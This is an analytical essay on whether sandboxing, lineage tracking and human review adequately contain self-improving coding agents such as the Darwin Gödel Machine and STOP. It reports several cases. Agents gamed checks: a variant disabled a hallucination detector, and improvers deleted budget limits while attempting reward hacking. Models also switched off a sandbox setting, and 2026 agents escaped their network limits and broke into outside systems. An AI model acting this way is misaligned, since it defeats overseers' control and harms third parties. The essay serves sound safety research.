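# The Case That Sandboxing, Human Review and Lineage Tracking Are Enough for Today's Self-Improving Agents

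## How today's self-improving agents change themselves

A self-improving agent is a program that uses an AI model to edit its own code and keeps the edits that raise its score on a set of tests. The AI model is a foundation model, a large neural network that a company has already trained on text and code, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, a foundation model turns one piece of text into another. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions (prompts), the tools for running commands and changing files, and the workflow that sets the order of steps. The model and its scaffold together make up the agent.

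Most self-improving agents today rewrite their scaffold and leave the model unchanged. Each round of rewriting produces a new version of the agent, called a variant. Many systems store variants in an archive and select parents for later rounds from it. A variant's lineage is the chain of parents and code changes that produced it. Another program, the outer loop, selects the parents, runs the tests and determines which variants to keep. Researchers usually write the outer loop by hand and leave it fixed.

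The people who run these experiments put their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and resources a program can reach. They also record each agent's lineage and read its code changes. They argue that these precautions are enough for today's agents. Their case depends largely on which parts of the system an agent can and cannot rewrite, and on what counts as an improvement.

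### From proof to testing

The ambition to build self-improving machines predates today's models. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more capable machines. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that he offered no algorithm for it. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a theoretical one in *Gödel Machines*. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

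The machine starts out with two programs. One interacts with the world and collects rewards by any ordinary method. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the cost of each operation, the available knowledge of the environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life T:

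u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof, until it proves that running one of them now yields more utility than leaving the code as it stands. The machine then runs that rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it stands includes continuing the search, so the comparison already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber derives from this that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method.

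He also noted that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without proof, so the machine has to pass over improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A real machine also has to pass over those it cannot prove in the time and memory available. For an agent built around a foundation model, requiring proof rules out nearly every change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent, such as one that runs tests. This would seem to help, but the effect depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a particular neural network will respond to a new tool, so Zhang and colleagues make the change first and then measure its effect.

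Replacing proof with testing weakens the check on each edit. A Gödel machine must prove that an edit raises its expected utility before running the new code, whereas today's agents test the new code on a sample of tasks. An edit that raises the score is therefore accepted even if it damages something outside the tests. The Gödel machine's proof would not guarantee safety either, because it concerns only the utility function that people wrote down and doesn't cover anything they left out.

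### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. It has one tool for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool can only show or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, the agent runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, which stays the same throughout.

A round opens with the choice of a parent. For each agent in the archive, the outer loop takes the score α, the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and computes

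s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

which climbs steeply around a score of 50%. It multiplies s by 1/(1 + n), where n counts the agent's earlier children that can still edit code. The product, divided by the total over the whole archive, is the agent's chance of selection. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets about 0.047, so the loop picks the stronger agent roughly ten times as often. After nine working children the stronger agent's weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. The rule favours good agents, then, but it keeps returning to neglected ones.

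A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then proposes what to change, according to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The main text describes the parent as analysing its own test logs and proposing a feature. o1 gets the same prompt in every round, containing the parent's code, the log of one failed attempt at a task, the parent's submitted code change, the task's hidden tests and their results. It must propose one general improvement to the agent, written like a feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because the prompt includes the hidden tests, a proposal could in principle put answers into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they read through logs and code changes by hand.

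The parent then treats the feature request as an ordinary programming job on its own code, and the result becomes the child. The whole design depends on the assumption that an agent changing its own scaffold is doing a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at changing itself.

Testing is expensive, so the loop tests each new agent in stages. The agent first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, the harder of the study's two benchmarks, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on 200 in total. On Polyglot, the cheaper benchmark, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to get the next 50, and testing ends there.

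The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, however low its score. The loop discards the rest. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the variants kept the basic ability to edit code. Zhang and colleagues keep the weak but working variants because a poor variant can have good descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

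### What eighty rounds produced

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and has to change the code, often in several files, so that hidden tests pass. The DGM experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have filtered for solvable tasks. Each agent's first 60 tasks come from only two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. Polyglot covers six programming languages, including C++, Java and Rust, and in most of its tasks the agent has to write a solution from scratch in a single file.

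Over 80 rounds, the best SWE-bench score climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 30.7%. The winning Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks used to guide the search. Such a gap is expected when a loop keeps the best of many variants by their results on one set of tasks, because some winners are lucky and some fit those tasks in particular. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it probably somewhat overstates the agent's ability. Some of the gain carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's share, although Polyglot was not used in its evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's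 20.0%.

The edits behind these numbers would be familiar to a programmer. The agent gained an editor that shows selected lines and replaces single passages, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task, takes earlier attempts into account, and has a model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting agent roughly matched the best open-source SWE-bench agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but scored below the closed commercial agents.

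Most of the gain on SWE-bench was possible without self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better edits. When Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent edit every variant, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points, reaching 39.0% on SWE-bench, and it reached 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. The archive mattered more. When each round built on the latest working variant, the score stopped at 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot. A version that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7% and 30.0%, between those scores and the full system's. Three repeated runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the differences there are not noise. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run of about two weeks.

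### Which parts an agent can reach

The DGM edits its tools, prompts and workflow, but it cannot edit the step that proposes changes, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. Other designers have made different choices about which parts an agent can edit.

Two years earlier Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a program that they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores such code, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take itself as input. For that purpose STOP scores an improver I by how well it improves solutions to other tasks:

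score(I) = the average, over all tasks, of u( I(u, s, L) )

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver receives its own source code and this score, and whatever it returns becomes the improver for the next round. There is no archive and no outside check that the new improver beats the old one. Average performance on a puzzle about noisy strings of bits rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

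An early problem with STOP shows why it matters which parts of the system an agent can edit. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing budget into the improver's own prompt. The improver could edit that prompt, and in later rounds it removed the limits and attempted reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver receives as an input and cannot rewrite.

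*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) lets an agent edit its entire Python codebase. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the archive, picks an improvement and implements it. Agents are ranked by a formula that gives half its weight to benchmark scores and a quarter each to low cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, the agent went from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. Each task is worth two percentage points, so some of that swing must be chance. Robeyns and colleagues point out that a five-minute limit per problem held down the early scores and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing, so the starting score understates what the underlying model could do.

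This system doesn't fully separate the agent from what checks it. The editable code includes the overseer, a second model process that by default checks every thirty seconds whether the agent is stuck or off task and can cancel its work. Two of the four benchmarks in the main run are also in the codebase that the agent edits.

The DGM's fixed proposal step also tied the system to programming, because its prompt refers to code repositories and GitHub reports. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one editable program that combines a task agent, which does the job under test, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent is almost empty. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase at a given location, and it also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds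 left. During the runs, hyperagents added their own components to the meta agent, such as a log that compares scores across generations and a file of notes on what had worked, which later generations consult.

Being able to edit the proposal step made little difference on programming. Hyperagents raised their full Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the DGM's. The gap was larger on one of the new tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a given research paper. The original DGM had a median score of zero over five runs, while hyperagents reached 71%. Part of that rise is trivial, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to put its answers in the required format. When the researchers rewrote the DGM's proposal prompt by hand for the new tasks, it reached 59%, and the difference between that and the hyperagents' score was not statistically significant.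 The clear benefit of the editable proposal step was that people no longer had to adapt the prompt themselves.

| System | What the agent can rewrite | What proposes the change | How the next parent is chosen | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, Zelikman and colleagues | The improver program, including its prompts and search method | The improver itself (editable) | Always the newest improver | Model, scoring function, tasks, number of rounds |
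| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Robeyns and colleagues | The whole codebase: tools, prompts, sub-agents, overseer | The best agent so far (editable) | Highest combined value for score, cost and speed | Model weights, the rule for picking the best agent |
| DGM, Zhang and colleagues | Tools, prompts and workflow | o1 with a set prompt (fixed) | Sampling by score and number of working children | Model, proposal step, parent selection, archive rules, benchmarks |
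| Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues | Task agent and meta agent, including memory, logging and control flow | The meta agent (editable) | Sampling by score and number of working children | Model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, parent selection in the main experiments |

The last column lists the parts that researchers still control by design. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for not letting agents change these parts: safety, preventing gamed evaluations, and keeping runs comparable. They do not regard the restrictions as permanent. A preliminary experiment already lets hyperagents modify the rule for choosing parents, and the paper names the evaluation procedure, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as parts that agents might edit later.

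### Scaffold edits and weight updates

None of the four systems changes its foundation model's weights during a run. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, the older idea of a system that can improve every part of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a possible DGM that rewrites its own training code to produce a new model, but they leave it for later because of the computation it would take.

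Ren and colleagues divide the field along this line. Updates to the model are slower, and they consolidate an ability so that it carries over to many tasks. Updates to the scaffold (some engineers say "harness") are faster and easier to undo. Scaffold edits are also much easier to oversee, because they are changes to a text file. A person can read them line by line, compare them with the previous version and put the old file back. An operator can restore an old set of weights too, but nobody can tell what the model has learned by comparing the old weights with the new ones. For this reason, Robeyns and colleagues expect higher risks from systems that update both the model and the scaffold.

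Anyone who runs an agent with frozen weights can still swap in a newer model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no further self-modification, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks. The simple starting agent solved only 19.0% with the same newer model, so the jump came from the combination of a better model and an evolved scaffold. This pattern did not hold on Polyglot, where the evolved scaffold beat the starting one by little more than one percentage point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, the model used to test variants during the search.

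## The argument that present safeguards are enough

Zhang and colleagues defend the safety of their experiments in three parts of the DGM paper: a safety discussion, an ethics statement and a short appendix. They never present the argument step by step, but together the passages contain five premises and a conclusion.

1. The agents run in isolation, so they cannot damage the computer that hosts them or act much beyond it.
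2. Limits on time, computing resources and scope bound what any run can do.
3. The archive records every change, so people can trace a fault and undo it.
4. People inspect the changes and have found nothing harmful in them.
5. Today's foundation models could do little harm anyway.

Therefore, present experiments are acceptably safe.

Zhang and colleagues report that every agent ran and modified itself inside a sandbox, which limited its ability to affect the host. In their ethics statement, they go further, writing that the agents had "no ability to modify the host environment" but did have limited network access.

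The first bound is a strict time limit on each execution. The researchers also confined the agents to one job, raising their scores on coding benchmarks by editing their own Python code. The ethics statement describes a wider scope that includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests. This is probably a slip, because the tests stay fixed in the rest of the paper. If agents could edit the harnesses, they could raise their scores by rewriting the tests, and the bounds in the second premise would be much weaker.

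The third premise rests on the archive, a "complete, auditable lineage" of code changes and test results that lets the researchers roll back a change or study it afterwards. They also monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But nobody had to approve a change before it took effect. According to another appendix, the system tests proposed self-modifications without human intervention, so the people in the fourth premise monitor the changes or review them later, but do not decide what enters the archive.

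Zhang and colleagues state the fifth premise in half a sentence. They write that the DGM operates "within safe research boundaries due to the current limitations of frontier FMs" (foundation models) and mitigations like sandboxing.

The researchers draw the conclusion in the short appendix, where they say they are confident that their work "was never unsafe" but add that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. This is a stronger claim than saying nothing went wrong, because a dangerous experiment can end well by luck. It covers only finished runs with particular models, so anyone who runs the published code with a newer model needs a new argument that doing so is safe.

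### Other versions of the case

Sakana AI's web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* gives a shorter version of the argument for general readers. Three of the five DGM researchers list the company as an affiliation. The page covers isolation, human supervision, limited web access and the record of changes, but leaves out the weakness of current models. It is also more confident about what the reviews found. The paper describes the changes as "primarily" about coding ability, but the company writes "solely", even though the same page reports a variant that cheated on a test.

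*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes the controls in more detail. Agents run in Docker containers, a common type of sandbox, with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and caps on time, memory and computing power. The researchers log every prompt, tool call, output, code change and failure, and have published the logs. They also hide the final test tasks from the agents, which stops the answers from leaking but, as they concede, does not stop an agent from gaming the tasks that guide its evolution.

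This argument, too, is limited to present systems. The safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable", and Zhang and colleagues worry that such systems could change faster than people can audit them. They add in an appendix that as these systems become more powerful, safety depends increasingly on how well the evaluation captures what people want. None of the five premises covers this condition. An agent can learn to exploit a bad test even if it stays within its sandbox and budget and is fully recorded.

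By the middle of 2026, other researchers were treating similar controls as standard practice. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another coding agent that edits its own code, follows its predecessors' protocol of no network access and read-only access to the host's files. It requires a new safety review before any wider use. Ren and colleagues describe current systems as "bounded, verifiable loops" within objectives and safety protocols that people designed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the risks of self-evolution "manageable with the right engineering controls", namely isolated testing, version control with rollback, and human review. Its review requirement is stricter than the DGM's, because a person has to approve each new skill before it enters the agent's production library. It also advises against letting production systems modify their own weights.

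### What the safeguards have to be enough for

Safety-critical industries use safety cases to make claims of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to advanced AI. A developer specifies the system, its setting and the unacceptable outcomes, then argues that the probability of those outcomes during a set deployment window is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The paper considers catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The harms at issue in a DGM run are smaller, but the claim that safeguards are "enough" still has no meaning unless it specifies the harm, the system and the period.

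A self-improving agent could damage the computer it runs on, for example by deleting files. It could act outside the experiment, say by reaching other machines over the network. Or researchers could release a variant with a flaw that harms its users. A sandbox guards against damage to the host and action outside the experiment for as long as the run lasts. It does nothing about a flawed release, because by then the agent has left it. The claim that safeguards suffice can therefore mean different things:

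| Claim | Harm to prevent | System | Period | Do Zhang and colleagues make the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment is safe to run | Damage to the host, action outside the experiment | The agents in the reported runs, with the models used there | The length of the run | Yes |
| The resulting agent is safe to use | A flawed agent harms its users | The finished agent in other people's environments | As long as anyone uses it | No |
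| The same safeguards would serve a stronger system | All of the above | Scaled-up agents, or agents with better models | Future runs and releases | No, they warn that the safeguards may fail |

Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the DGM's agents in real development environments, and they discourage others from using such agents without a sandbox or where security matters. *Mendel Gödel Machine* also acknowledges that its evolved agents have had no dedicated safety audit.

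To refute these researchers, a critic has to show that a premise failed in the runs they did, or that the same argument fails for comparable experiments with the models in use now. Proving that no sandbox could hold a program far more intelligent than people would not refute them, because their argument is only about such experiments.

A better complaint is that the claim has no stated end point. Clymer and colleagues say that extending the deployment window requires reassessing the system, and that auditors should withdraw approval when new evidence undermines the safety case. Neither the DGM's safety discussion nor the one in *Hyperagents* specifies a model, a capability or a test result at which the argument would no longer hold. Without an agreed criterion of this kind, "safe for now" is hard to test.

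### Controls and inability

Clymer and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is that a system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions in place. They illustrate the first with a robber who cannot steal a diamond because he is an infant, and the second with one who cannot because he is in jail.

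The fifth premise is an inability argument, and the other four describe controls, some stronger than others. Isolation and limits can prevent harm, while records and inspection can only reveal it, so they help only if somebody looks while the damage can still be reversed. Rolling back the archive, for example, restores the old code but does not bring back data that has left the sandbox.

None of the five premises depends on the models being well behaved. Clymer and colleagues would call an argument that did a trustworthiness argument, which holds that a system could cause harm but reliably doesn't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) instead contrasts control arguments with "intrinsic" ones, and counts both a lack of ability and training to refuse harmful requests as intrinsic. Clymer and colleagues' finer division, which separates these two, is more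 useful for the DGM because the case relies on the models' weakness and not on their training.

A full inability argument takes a lot of evidence. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists ways the system could cause harm and designs safe stand-in tasks for them. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, and by a wide enough margin to allow for later improvements. Zhang and colleagues offer no such tests in their safety discussion of the DGM and take the limits of current models as given.

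The margin is a particular problem for self-improving agents. Clymer and colleagues warn that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task, so a model may be capable of more than its evaluators saw. A self-improving agent searches for those better scaffolds. *Ouroboros* (2026), on an agent that edits its own core code, adds that an agent that can choose which model it calls could switch to a more capable or less restricted one through an ordinary change of settings. The premise about weak models might then stop being true during a run. *Ouroboros* therefore treats the choice of model as a configuration change that needs an audit.

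A control argument makes the harsher assumption that some of the AI systems pursue their best available strategy for causing harm. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, takes this approach furthest, with containment that "does not rely on the model's cooperation". The system's fixed core, the kernel, grades solutions in a separate sandbox and keeps credentials and hidden test data out of the agent's reach. It rejects any edit that changes a kernel file by even one byte. These are design rules, and a full control argument would also need a red team to try to get around them.

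Clymer and colleagues expect control arguments to remain useful for longer than inability arguments. For advanced systems, they rate inability arguments as weak, since an AI that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too. They rate control arguments as moderate to strong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which revises a Google DeepMind safety case, similarly concludes that many objections that would defeat an inability argument alone matter less once the case relies on controls. For example, a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, which undermines the evidence of inability but, on this analysis, does not apply to the control arguments.

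That seems to overrate controls. Clymer and colleagues require a control argument to show that the system cannot evade its restrictions, and a model could hide its skill at evasion as well as any other skill. Better models therefore weaken the DGM's case in two ways, by making it less certain that an escape would do little harm and by making an escape more likely. The strength of the controls depends partly on the fifth premise, so that premise is not an independent backup for them.

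### Why run the experiments at all

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on its benefits. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues judge that the benefits of the DGM research outweigh the risks, citing better methods for controlled, auditable self-improvement. They hope that a loop that raises coding scores could also make agents safer or easier to understand if researchers tested for those qualities.

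The researchers tried this on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. Over 150 rounds, the DGM searched for agents that avoided this, testing each on three SWE-bench tasks. One variant scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting made-up tool calls from the output. Another variant scored a perfect 2, but only by disabling the researchers' detector. The method can apparently reduce a fault that people know how to measure, but its results depend on how sound the measurement is.

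Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving agents written principles of conduct from the start, and adding a part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the agent but that the agent cannot modify. Both remain proposals. They caution that the system would need some incentive to keep the principles as it rewrites itself.

The other benefit is that researchers can observe problems early, even if the agents become no safer. Zelikman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they would rather observe problems first with GPT-4 in simplified settings than with more powerful models in real-world use. They saw little harm in doing so, because they did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand and so thought it gave no new help to anyone bent on misuse. Researchers cannot rely on that comparison for later systems. In 2025 the DGM's best Polyglot agent far outscored Aider, a coding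 agent that people had developed and tested against the same benchmark for over a year.

Seeing problems early is a reason to experiment while the models are still weak, but it gives less support to running the same loop on a larger scale. Sakana AI plans to scale up the DGM and let it improve the training of the foundation models at its core. This argument would not cover that work.

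## What a sandbox stops and what it lets through

A coding agent runs commands to read a project's files, change them and test the project. Much of what it runs is code that a model has just written and no person has read. On a researcher's own computer, one careless command could delete unrelated files, and a program stuck in a loop could use up all the memory. The first premise of the safety case is that the agent runs in a sandbox, where such mistakes do little harm.

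### What a container isolates

The usual sandbox in this research is a container, often built with a program called Docker. A container is a set of ordinary programs that can access only part of the machine they run on. The operating system gives them their own files, list of running programs and network connection. Much of the protection depends on settings the researchers choose.

| Resource | What the container does | What the protection depends on |
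|---|---|---|
| Files | Programs inside see their own files and not the host's | Which folders the researchers share between host and container |
| Processes | Programs inside cannot see or stop programs outside | No special privileges for the container, and no usable flaw in the operating system |
| Network | Programs inside get a separate connection, which the researchers can filter or cut | Somebody changing the settings, because a standard Docker container can reach the internet |
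| Memory and processor | The operating system enforces a ceiling | Somebody setting the ceiling, because Docker has none by default |
| Running time | Nothing by itself | A timer outside the container that shuts it down |

Containers deal well with accidents. If an agent wrecks its workspace, the researchers delete the container and start a new one from the same template. Accidents are also the most common hazard in these experiments. Nearly half of the DGM's variants on SWE-bench had lost the basic ability to edit code.

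A container is weaker against a program that tries to escape. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine adds a barrier by running its own kernel on simulated hardware. But neither a container nor a virtual machine protects a badly secured computer that the sandbox can connect to.

### What has to stay open

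The DGM's agents call foundation models that run on their providers' servers, so they could do nothing in a completely sealed container. Every step of their work sends text out of the sandbox and brings text back. The scaffold determines what goes into the outgoing text, and the agent rewrites the scaffold, so a connection for model calls can carry anything the agent can read.

Researchers can restrict the agent's connection to its model by placing a relay outside the container that forwards requests only to that model, holds the access key, and counts and records the calls. A rewritten agent could still send odd text to the model's provider, but it could not contact anyone else or run up an unlimited bill. Researchers could instead run an openly available model on their own machines, which removes the need for an outside connection but rules out the closed commercial models that these studies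 used.

Results also have to leave the sandbox, because the outer loop needs each variant's code, logs and answers to the test tasks. A container restricts what a program can access, but it does not check whether the program's output is correct. Zelikman and colleagues report that in an early version of STOP, one rewritten program returned its predictions as an array of an unexpected shape. The scoring function raised no error and calculated an accuracy of over 1000%, and this false score came out through the normal route without any barrier failing.

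The archive supplies the parents for later rounds, so a variant can still influence them after its container is deleted. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also give the meta agent access to the entire archive of earlier agents and their results. The sandbox therefore isolates successive agents from the host but not from one another. This lets the method accumulate improvements, but it would also pass on a hidden fault just as well.

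People also take the finished code away. Once they run it on their own machines, it has whatever access they give it.

### How the two systems contain their agents

The DGM's sandboxes had strict time limits and what Zhang and colleagues call "limited" network access. In the paper's safety discussion and ethics statement, they do not say which addresses an agent could reach. This matters because a container that can contact only a model provider is much tighter than one that can also download software from public sites. Zhang and colleagues promise to remove access keys from the published logs, which suggests that keys could have ended up there. They also plan to release the code with sandboxing on by default and without any component that grants elevated system access.

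The Docker containers in *Hyperagents* had "no general external network access". The word "general" allows for exceptions, which must include calls to the closed models. The tasks had little contact with the outside world. Even the robotics task used a simulated four-legged robot. The agent wrote a reward function, a formula for scoring the robot's behaviour, and the researchers used it to train the robot.

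Both systems give their agents a lot of freedom inside the container. Each starting agent has a tool that runs any command, and the agents write in Python, which can express any computation. Neither system limits agents to a list of approved actions, so the host's safety depends almost entirely on the container. Neither paper's safety discussion reports a test in which someone tried to break out of the container or find an unintended network connection from inside it. The evidence for the premise is a description of the setup and the lack of reported problems.

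### A sandbox switch that the model could edit

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a model would remove a sandbox when it could. They gave STOP a function for running code, with a setting that turned a sandbox on. The starting improver had the sandbox on, but the model could turn it off by changing one word, because the improver was also the program the model had to improve.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 for 10,000 separate improvements each to this starting program. They searched the text of each proposal for the setting switched off or for a standard Python command that executes text as code. In a second version of the test, the starting program included a comment telling the model not to change the setting.

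| Proposals that avoided the sandbox (95% interval) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program without a warning | 0.12% (0.07 to 0.21) | 0.42% (0.31 to 0.57) |
| Starting program with the warning | 0.17% (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.46% (0.35 to 0.61) |

The warning did not lower the rate for either model. Both rates were slightly higher with it, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers read the proposals by hand, they found no stated wish to do harm. The models gave efficiency or something similar as the reason in their comments, in one case describing the change as a "more efficient scoring mechanism". Zelikman and colleagues caution that "intent" is hard to define for a model, and it hardly matters for containment. Sandboxes slow programs down, so a model asked for improvements may remove one simply to save time.

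These figures are based on what the proposals contained, not on what happened when somebody ran them. The text search also flags harmless uses of the Python command and misses any proposal that avoids the sandbox in different words, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.42%. Zelikman and colleagues add that the models of the time disabled the sandbox in simple ways that people could easily detect.

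Although the rate is low, a self-improving agent makes many proposals. If each of 80 rounds, the length of a DGM run, carried an independent 0.42% chance, the chance of at least one such proposal would be

1 − (1 − 0.0042)^80 ≈ 0.29

The real risk in such a run could be quite different, because the DGM uses another model and does not put its sandbox setting in the agent's code. The calculation also leaves out selection, which can turn a rare edit into a common one. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on computing budget, most of the first programs still stayed within them. But the programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver kept those. The stated reason for deleting the limits from STOP's prompt was "simplification." In at least one case, the model tried to get around a limit that did not depend on the prompt. STOP gave the improver a connection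 to the language model with a fixed allowance, and the model proposed creating a new connection with a larger allowance.

A limit written in code the agent can edit lasts only as long as each new version keeps it, and the search may favour versions that don't. A limit enforced from outside still applies after the agent has rewritten its whole program. The DGM and *Hyperagents* therefore have a better design, with a container around the agent, than STOP, whose switch is in editable code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's overseer has a similar weakness, since the agent can edit it too.

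STOP tested models from 2023, so its results don't show how often later models would remove the sandbox. GPT-4 removed it about three and a half times as often as GPT-3.5, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Later training may have made models more careful about sandbox settings, or better at finding ways around them.

### Three failures of containment in 2026

The incidents of 2026 involved limits that developers had placed outside the agent. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with agents on other tasks, although their sandboxes could use one internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents used that service to do both, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that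 hosts AI models and datasets. They had outside access from 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left Anthropic's security tests connected to the internet, though the company had assumed they were offline and had told its models so. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest cases dated from April, and the company found them on 23 and 24 July.

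In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false because the network restrictions had a gap. Monitoring was much faster this time, flagging the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

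None of these agents was rewriting its own code, and they ran on far stronger models than the DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI describes the main model in the July incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, and Anthropic's cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The incidents are not evidence that any DGM agent escaped or could have escaped.

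The tasks also differed. In July and in Anthropic's tests, the models were instructed to break into something, and they ran without some of the safeguards that the companies put on public releases. A DGM agent fixes bugs and solves programming exercises, so it has less reason to probe a network. But an agent can also start probing when it has difficulty with a harmless task, as happened in the September case. That agent was looking for information about a person who had written a blog post, and it began testing its network access after its ordinary searches failed. OpenAI said that its training already penalised this behaviour, so the penalty had not removed it.

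### Is misconfiguration a fault of isolation?

A defender of the DGM can reply that these were failures of practice, in which somebody left a connection open or filtered it badly, and that a properly closed sandbox would have held. Anthropic's account supports this reading. Its models reached the internet through an open connection without having to break anything, and the company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Modal, a cloud provider, makes a similar point about the July incident, in which the agents used a sandbox it hosted as a base for their attack. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer says that its platform was not compromised and that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet.

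The reply is right that the incidents do not show isolation to be impossible. Small experiments are easier to isolate than a company's research network, which contains many shared services that may each offer an unexpected way out. A DGM run needs little more than a container, a store for the results and a connection to a model, so a careful team could list every connection, remove most of them and test the rest.

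The safety case assumes that particular agents were isolated, which depends on how their sandboxes were configured in practice. Anthropic and its partner specialise in this kind of testing, and neither knew that internet access was open. University researchers are unlikely to make fewer mistakes merely because their aims are modest, although they have less equipment to misconfigure.

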